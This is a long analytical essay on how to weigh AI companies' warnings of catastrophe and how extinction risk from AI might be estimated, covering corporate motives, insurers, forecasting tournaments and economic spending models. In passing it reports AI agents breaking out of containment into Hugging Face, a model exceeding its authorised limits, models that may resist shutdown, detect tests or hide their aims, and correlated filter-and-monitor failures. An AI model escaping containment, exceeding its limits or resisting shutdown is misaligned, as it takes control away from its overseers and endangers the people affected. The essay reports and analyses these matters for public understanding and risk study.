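The fear is also older than the companies, though the industry has spread it very widely. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence.

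Public statements are weak evidence of belief because they are so easy to make. In 2023 Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which required nothing specific of OpenAI. Two months earlier he had criticised a letter that called for a six-month pause in building more powerful systems, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). But even support for a pause can be self-interested. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated a rival company, xAI, which would have benefited if the leading companies had paused.

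### People who gave something up

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take the shares away. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, about ten weeks before the company's shares went on sale.

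Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment, or making AI do what people intend, supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". These statements do little to promote a company that markets itself on safety. He also said that the threat from present models is low, according to Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ*, which does little to promote those models either.

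Critics of AI can also build careers on their warnings. The newsletter Big Technology mentions podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that these rewards don't invalidate what the critics say. A researcher who left Anthropic could probably have earned more by staying until the share sale. Departures like this are good evidence that some staff mean what they say, but they don't show what executives believe, and the thousands who stayed may disagree.

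### Pauses and releases

OpenAI has slowed down several times. Axios reported in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It stopped further work in September after another escape. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

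Delaying a model delays its sales, so these decisions are evidence that the warnings are not purely marketing. The evidence is weakened because a company that cares only about money would also have reasons to pause after such a breach, to limit lawsuits and reassure customers. Suppose that company would pause in 60% of such cases, and a company that feared a catastrophe would pause in 90%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would be only 60% confident, after a pause, that the company was sincere. The percentages are invented, but a pause after a public embarrassment is clearly weaker evidence than one that nobody expected. OpenAI also kept building, and by 1 December the UK AI Security Institute had published tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

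Anthropic's record contains evidence both for and against the view that its warnings are a way of selling the product. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts a public exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed acts that clash with the company's warnings. Dario Amodei answered with a list of costly precautions, including strict biology filters, a delay to Claude Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned firms. He also cited Anthropic's quarrel with the US Department of War. Anthropic bars the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it says this has cost it revenue. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That was a real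 sacrifice, though it concerned misuse by governments and not extinction.

Calvin's most damaging example is Anthropic's pledge to pause. In 2023 the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if rivals carried on, but it dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. It had already loosened the policy once. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic had promised to set out detailed warning signs for the next level of danger before it reached the level below, but released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without doing so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define thresholds for the next level.

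Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic also released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. They add that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. That seems low for a company whose head of alignment science has no plan for superintelligence, but computing power is an incomplete measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

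Sincere people could still behave this way. Coxon says Anthropic believes it has to get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. But this reasoning nearly always leads to the choice that also makes money. We can therefore infer little from releases about whether the company is sincere, but the broken pledge is a good reason not to rely on its voluntary promises.

### Rules that suit the companies

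David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to gain control over its regulators and of damaging start-ups. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, answered that start-ups are among the company's most important customers, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. The California law that Anthropic supported also counts against Sacks's accusation, because its strictest requirements apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

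Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, is better evidence of self-interest. The bill would have overridden much of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said any override should be narrow and come with a stronger national standard. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the proposed standard was too weak to justify the override. A weak national law would help every large developer by removing stricter state rules, so the worry about industry influence is reasonable even if Anthropic doesn't plan to crush small rivals.

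### What investors learned

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents in June 2026, so the September warnings came while it was preparing to sell shares. If the warnings were meant as advertising, they had unwelcome side effects. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes a September poll of about 2,300 people in which 64% thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. The pollster, Blue Rose Research, has faced criticism for leading questions in its AI surveys. In August, the investor Gavin Baker had already complained that Amodei's warnings were feeding a backlash against data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*.

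But the warnings did not drive investors away. They reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* calls that a record, although the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that SpaceX's offering raised about $86 billion in June. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave investors far fewer pages of warnings, so a company evidently doesn't need them to attract money.

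Anthropic lists risks on 93 of the 335 pages in its public filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies do not develop and deploy it responsibly. It says it tries to reduce such risks, but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". It also warns that models may resist being shut down, or notice that they are being tested, which makes their safety harder to judge.

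American securities law explains much of this. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the important risks of buying them. If it leaves one out, investors who lose money can sue the company, its directors and the banks that managed the sale. Listing an unlikely danger does almost no harm, while omitting one that later occurs could ruin the company. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says long lists of risks are common (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Amodei had talked about catastrophe in public for years, so Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have left it out of the filing.

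The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic risked little by talking about extinction until its directors had to sign a legal document. The signature adds less weight to the warning than this suggests, because the law does not require the company to give a probability, and a statement that something "could" happen is easy to defend. The document also lists the company's dependence on Taiwanese chips (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*) and present harms, including possible effects on users' mental health and particular risks to children (The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

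The filing's emphasis is more revealing. Mowshowitz, who is himself worried about extinction, thinks Anthropic played down the danger to look like a normal company. Anthropic also presents what it fears most, AI that helps build its own successors, as a competitive advantage.

### People with nothing to sell

Bengio and Russell do not sell chatbots, and both believe AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. In September 2026 he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Other academics with no AI company to promote, including Narayanan, Kapoor and the linguist Emily Bender, reject the forecasts. Bender also objects to news coverage that treats people in the industry as the experts. Several people on both sides have written popular books on AI, so they have some personal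 interest in the debate. The concern exists outside the industry, but independent experts disagree about whether it is justified.

The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 extinction statement, published a statement against Anthropic in November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. At least 80 people signed it, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that it "races to build" the self-improving AI it warns about.

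The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, not of inventing the danger. Tegmark complains that its leaders warn of extinction in public while racing towards it in private, which matters only if the warning might be true. The group is too mixed to count as a panel of independent experts on extinction. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists among the signatories a co-founder of rival xAI and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. It also notes that the statement is not a technical test of Anthropic's models.

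### What insurers do

Insurers lose money if they misjudge AI's risks, either by paying claims they didn't expect or by losing customers to cheaper rivals. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from standard business policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, although few had reached customers' policies (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*).

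Insurers mainly fear that many customers will claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year and almost never more than $140 million. If all the firms use the same AI model and any fault would hit them all, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company, but not thousands of linked claims.

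This supports the idea that AI could cause large-scale harm through a shared failure. It is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction, because insurers would face no claims afterwards. The lawsuits that worry insurers are ones like a solar company's claim for at least $110 million over a false statement by Google's AI. An insurer may also exclude a risk because it has too little data to price it, not because it thinks a disaster is likely.

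Insurers also have something to sell. They are marketing separate AI policies, as they did for pollution and hacking, according to law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimated, in a report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry dismissed such warnings as overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

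### When a motive matters

Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%", so its weight depends on his knowledge, his honesty and what he stands to gain. Hugging Face confirmed the break-in at its company, and METR examined the agents' records, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI's motives to believe it happened. Anthropic's account of scientists who used Claude for research on dangerous viruses is closer to Hubinger's estimate, because the company withheld details that outsiders would need to check it.

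Whether an argument is sound also doesn't depend on who makes it. The claim that a very capable system would resist being switched off in order to reach its goal is no less true if it comes from an executive rather than a professor. Motives can still distort the evidence as a whole, because a company chooses which experiments to run and publish. If it ran 20 tests and published only the most frightening results, those results could all be accurate and still give a false overall impression. The remedy is to let outsiders choose the tests and see all the results.

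The same standard applies to sceptics, whose interests affect how much weight their claims deserve but don't make them wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the AI laboratories, called their fears a "distraction". A slowdown would cost Nvidia sales, so his reassurance deserves less weight. He also said that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down, which deserves more weight because it goes against his interest. Baker and Sacks are technology investors, and Trump, who called the warnings "a hoax", has based his policy on rapid growth.

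Franzen, a technology journalist, says he has taken no money from companies that make generative AI. His main argument is that he expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it. This is weak, because a chess program can beat every human player even though it is designed only to win. His claim that people will use AI to hurt one another is more convincing, because criminals and governments already do.

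## How can the risk of an unprecedented disaster be estimated?

There has been no clear case of a catastrophe caused by AI, so researchers cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases, as an insurer does with fires in similar houses. They rely instead on the lack of disasters so far, comparisons with other events, chains of reasoning and the judgement of forecasters. Their estimates sometimes differ more than a thousandfold.

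### What four quiet years prove

People have used chatbots on a mass scale for about four years. No single event in that time clearly counts as an AI catastrophe, although some deaths from AI-assisted targeting in war are hard to classify. This short record is consistent with a wide range of risk levels.

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

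p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four years, the bound is about 53%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

The 53% figure is the lowest yearly risk that four years without a disaster can rule out by this standard, not an estimate of the risk itself. Those four years are still evidence against the most alarming claims. Someone who began by thinking that yearly risks of 10% and 0.1% were equally plausible should lower their confidence in the 10% figure from 50% to 40%. If the two candidates were 1% and 0.01%, confidence in the higher one would fall only to 49%.

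A constant probability is also a poor assumption, because the systems keep changing. METR's time horizon for leading models rose from a few minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in 2026, so the lack of a disaster in 2023 is weak evidence about the risk from today's agents. Suppose the yearly risk began at 0.1% and doubled each year. There would be a 98.5% chance of no disaster in the first four years, but the risk in the eighth year would be 12.8%. The risk could also fall, for instance if hospitals repaired their old computers faster than attackers improved.

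Near misses are more informative than years without incidents. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face exposed specific failures of isolation and monitoring, which engineers can look for in other systems.

### Which past technology is the right one?

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to suggest how likely an outcome is. The smaller catastrophes have some reasonable reference classes. NotPetya in 2017, the CrowdStrike outage in 2024 and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 each cost more than $1 billion. If such failures occur independently and at a steady rate, three in ten years implies about a 78% chance of at least one more in the next five. This is a baseline, and it does not show how much AI would add to the risk.

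Extinction has no comparable baseline. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, nevertheless collected possible reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. He calls the work a "rough, non-academic exercise". Some of his averages for extinction over fifty years are:

| Reference class | What he compares with human extinction | Weighted average |
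|---|---|---|
| Other proposed threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance that they kill everyone | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | Extrapolation from serious incidents | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given that none has caused it | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |

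The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Someone who compares AI with asteroids will worry much less than someone who compares it with the arrival of humans, which was disastrous for many large animals.

Even within one class, the estimate depends on how a researcher counts its members. For inventions, Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption that gives the next invention a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing extinction after n harmless ones. A list of 80 inventions gives about 0.6%, while grouping the same 80 into seven categories gives about 6%. The assumption also gives a new invention a 50% chance of causing extinction before any evidence is considered, which most people would find absurd.

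Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class can be used to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They contrast this with asteroid impacts, where astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one occurs. No similar law relates small AI failures, such as a deleted inbox, to human extinction.

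Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other's comparison with one it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. This is a fair defence of the method as a way to understand a disagreement, but it doesn't make any of the percentages reliable.

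### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also split a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results, as with the stages of a biological attack. In the best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith estimated a more than 10% chance that by 2070 power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future.

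*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists Carlsmith's premises. In outline, they are that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion; that some of these systems have goals nobody intended and seek power to achieve them; that they succeed on such a scale that humanity permanently loses power; and that this loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

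A chain lets people say which step they doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, could accept that AI will become far more capable and still deny that people would lose control of it. But small changes in the probability of each step greatly change the result. If a chain has six steps and each is 60% likely, the result is about 5%. At 70% each it is 12%, and at 80% it is 26%. Hardly anyone can tell whether a claim about the politics of 2050 is 70% or 80% likely, so a result such as "11.8%" would be falsely precise.

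Carlsmith also points out that people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the estimate. Leaving out possible routes to disaster also lowers it. Carlsmith treats his estimates as lower bounds because a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true. Similarly, a study of billion-dollar computer failures that covered only attacks would have missed the CrowdStrike outage, which was an accident.

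Multiplying the probabilities in a chain can also give a wrong estimate when the steps share a cause. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past a filter and a monitor, and each fails once in 100 cases. If the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 cases. But if the two run on the same model and the monitor misses half of what the filter misses, both fail once in 200 cases.

Another problem arises when the estimates at each step are very uncertain. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is 2.1%, about 20 times the most likely value. The 0.1% figure better describes the world we probably live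 in, but the average is a better basis for deciding how much to spend on protection, because the less likely case accounts for nearly all the expected loss.

RAND's study of extinction avoided these difficulties by not estimating the odds at all.

### What forecasters expect

The largest test of expert judgement on these questions took place in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars. They exchanged arguments for months and earned rewards for persuading one another.

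The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Estimates also varied widely within each group, and few people changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

The gap was wider still when the Forecasting Research Institute later selected people who disagreed strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The study had only 22 participants, chosen for their disagreement, so these figures show how far apart informed people can be but not how common each view is.

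By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

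Results on the other questions don't support the conclusion that the AI experts are also right about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Climate experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen.

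Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Accuracy on the short-term questions was not clearly related to views on long-term risk, so we cannot use the results to choose between 3% and 0.38%. But a superforecaster whose low figure depended on slow AI progress now has a good reason to raise it.

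The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel called LEAP, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public.

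The next survey, conducted in May and June 2026, asked about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers:

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about AI disasters that kill dozens of people, although they had been sceptical about extinction in 2022. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

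The survey also asked about a far worse event, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. The 2030 estimate is about twelve times higher with rapid progress, which is another reason not to assume a constant risk.

Small changes in wording can distort this kind of survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers noticed a problem with a question that asked people to predict other panellists' answers. Such a prediction is different from the probability of the event. If ten people each think there is a 30% chance of rain, none of them will answer that it is going to rain, so the correct prediction of how many will say so is zero, even though they all think rain is possible.

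### Are these numbers just guesses?

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities of this kind "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good personal record, and none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI. They add that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a number that nobody can explain to them.

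Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. The second will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet on ordinary questions the two will have almost identical records. Using one common scoring rule, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling them apart. A superforecaster's success with elections is therefore little evidence that their estimate of 0.38% is better than 0.001%.

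They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already fear or admire AI's power are more likely to study it. That is plausible, but selection can also lower the estimates. A tournament about AI may fail to attract people who think it is overrated, but it may also fail to attract people who are certain it will kill everyone.

The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability even if nobody states it. A government that refuses to pay for a precaution is acting as if the risk is too small to justify the price. Leaving the probability unstated makes that judgement harder to criticise without making it better founded.

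Both sides are partly right. A figure such as 10% for extinction is a guess, and nobody should treat it like an insurer's estimate. But the lack of data doesn't justify acting as if the probability were zero, which would also be a guess. A government can often decide whether to take a precaution without an exact figure if it knows roughly how high the risk would have to be to make the precaution worthwhile.

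### Working out an expected loss

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000,000 / 10,000, or 100 deaths a year. Now suppose a programme would remove a fifth of this risk. American agencies commonly value a prevented death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the programme would be worth 100 × $10 million × 1/5, or $200 million a year. The table also shows the results if the true probability is ten times higher or lower.

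| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Yearly value of removing a fifth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $200 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $20 million |

A programme that costs $50 million a year is worth buying in the first two cases but not the third, because it breaks even at a probability of 1 in 40,000. Officials who disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000 can still agree to pay, since both are above that level. If the programme cost $1 billion, they would have to argue about which estimate is right.

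In nearly every year nobody would die, which makes the cost hard for a politician to defend. In the rare year when a disaster did happen, hospitals and governments might collapse under the strain.

The method becomes much less useful when it includes extinction. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8.2 billion people adds 8,200 expected deaths a year, 82 times as many as the original disaster. The total then depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which is the probability researchers know least about. If somebody changes it from one in a million to one in a billion, with no evidence for either figure, the 8,200 expected deaths fall to about eight.

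### How much should society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a model of the whole economy. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head.

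In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which arrives at the end of a fixed period. More spending lowers the risk but leaves less to live on. At the best level of spending,

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by yearly consumption, about 180 for an average American. For a cautious first estimate, Jones uses an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Multiplying the three numbers (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) implies spending roughly 1.8% of GDP.

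His main calculation makes more detailed assumptions:

- Without any spending, the risk of extinction is 1%, and it arrives after ten years.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending the equivalent of one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- People care only about themselves and place no value on future generations.

If society spends a share s of GDP each year for ten years, the remaining risk is therefore 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10s). The best share is 15.8%, or about $13,400 a year for each American, and it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the best share to 29.5%.

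Jones's inputs are uncertain, so he also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of the runs it was best to spend at least 1%, but in 33% it was best to spend nothing.

The result is most sensitive to the share of the risk that spending can remove. If that share is 20% instead of 50%, the best level of spending falls to 5.9% of GDP, the lowest figure from any single change that Jones reports. Halving the initial risk lowers it to 8.3%. The best level does not fall in proportion to the initial risk. Solving his equation with the other assumptions unchanged gives a best level of zero once the initial risk is below about 0.24%.

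This threshold is in the middle of the range that forecasters dispute. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers the whole period to 2100, so their figure for the next ten years could well be below 0.24%, while the AI experts' could be above it. The model cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows that people can support large spending without believing the risk is high or caring about distant generations.

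Its weakest assumption is that spending reduces risk at the rate Jones chose. No experiment has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of research removes, and there may be too few capable researchers to use even 1% of GDP well. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use a different model and reach a conclusion similar to Jones's. They find that even at a risk of about 1%, it would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. Their figure is the value of avoiding the risk, not a budget for a programme that could do so.

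### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments have to decide while this evidence is still poor, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm that rules could have prevented. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

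Rapid progress makes the dilemma worse. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, a study that takes a year to run and publish describes models that can only handle tasks an eighth as long as current models can. The report, for example, covers evidence published before December 2025 and appeared in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

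Tests before release don't fully solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

One compromise is an "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises in advance to tighten security and monitor use more closely if, for example, a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. This postpones precautions until there is some evidence that people need them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, also describes a stricter approach in which developers must provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, so a lack of evidence prevents the release instead of allowing it.

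Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many with if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues note that these frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. Outsiders cannot check whether an AI company has kept a promise to keep risk "acceptable". The company can also rewrite its conditions, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause.

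Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a similar position. It accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but argues that waiting for proof is not an option when the harm would be severe. For some risks, the researchers would wait until the relevant abilities are closer, because they expect progress without large sudden jumps. Waiting seems sensible for a risk that gives some warning, but it is more dangerous when the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself.

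Precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse need less evidence than permanent or expensive ones. A requirement to report incidents can end after two years if it proves useless, and hospital backup systems are worth having whatever causes a failure.

### Six questions to ask about any claim

The same questions apply to an advertisement for an AI product and to a warning of disaster.

1. *Did it happen in a test or in ordinary use?* Taking over a simulated network shows what a model can do, but not how many real companies it will damage.
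2. *Compared with what?* A chatbot that gives some bad medical advice could still be an improvement if people would otherwise have found worse advice, or none.
3. *Out of how many?* Six break-ins during 141,006 test runs and six during ten would justify very different responses.
4. *Who measured it?* A company's own figures may be accurate, but an independent test deserves more weight.
5. *Which model, and when?* The best laboratory trial of novices used models from 2025, so it cannot settle what the models of late 2026 could help them do.
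6. *What would change the verdict?* Someone who says AI is harmless, or that it will kill everyone, should be able to name a result that would make them less sure.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic claims that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. His estimate concerns models that do not exist yet. It isn't based on tests or ordinary use, and there are no past cases to count. The most useful question to ask him is therefore what would change his estimate. He might lower it if researchers could reliably detect when a model was hiding its aims, and raise it if agents began to resist being shut down outside tests. Sceptics who put the chance near zero should answer the same question.
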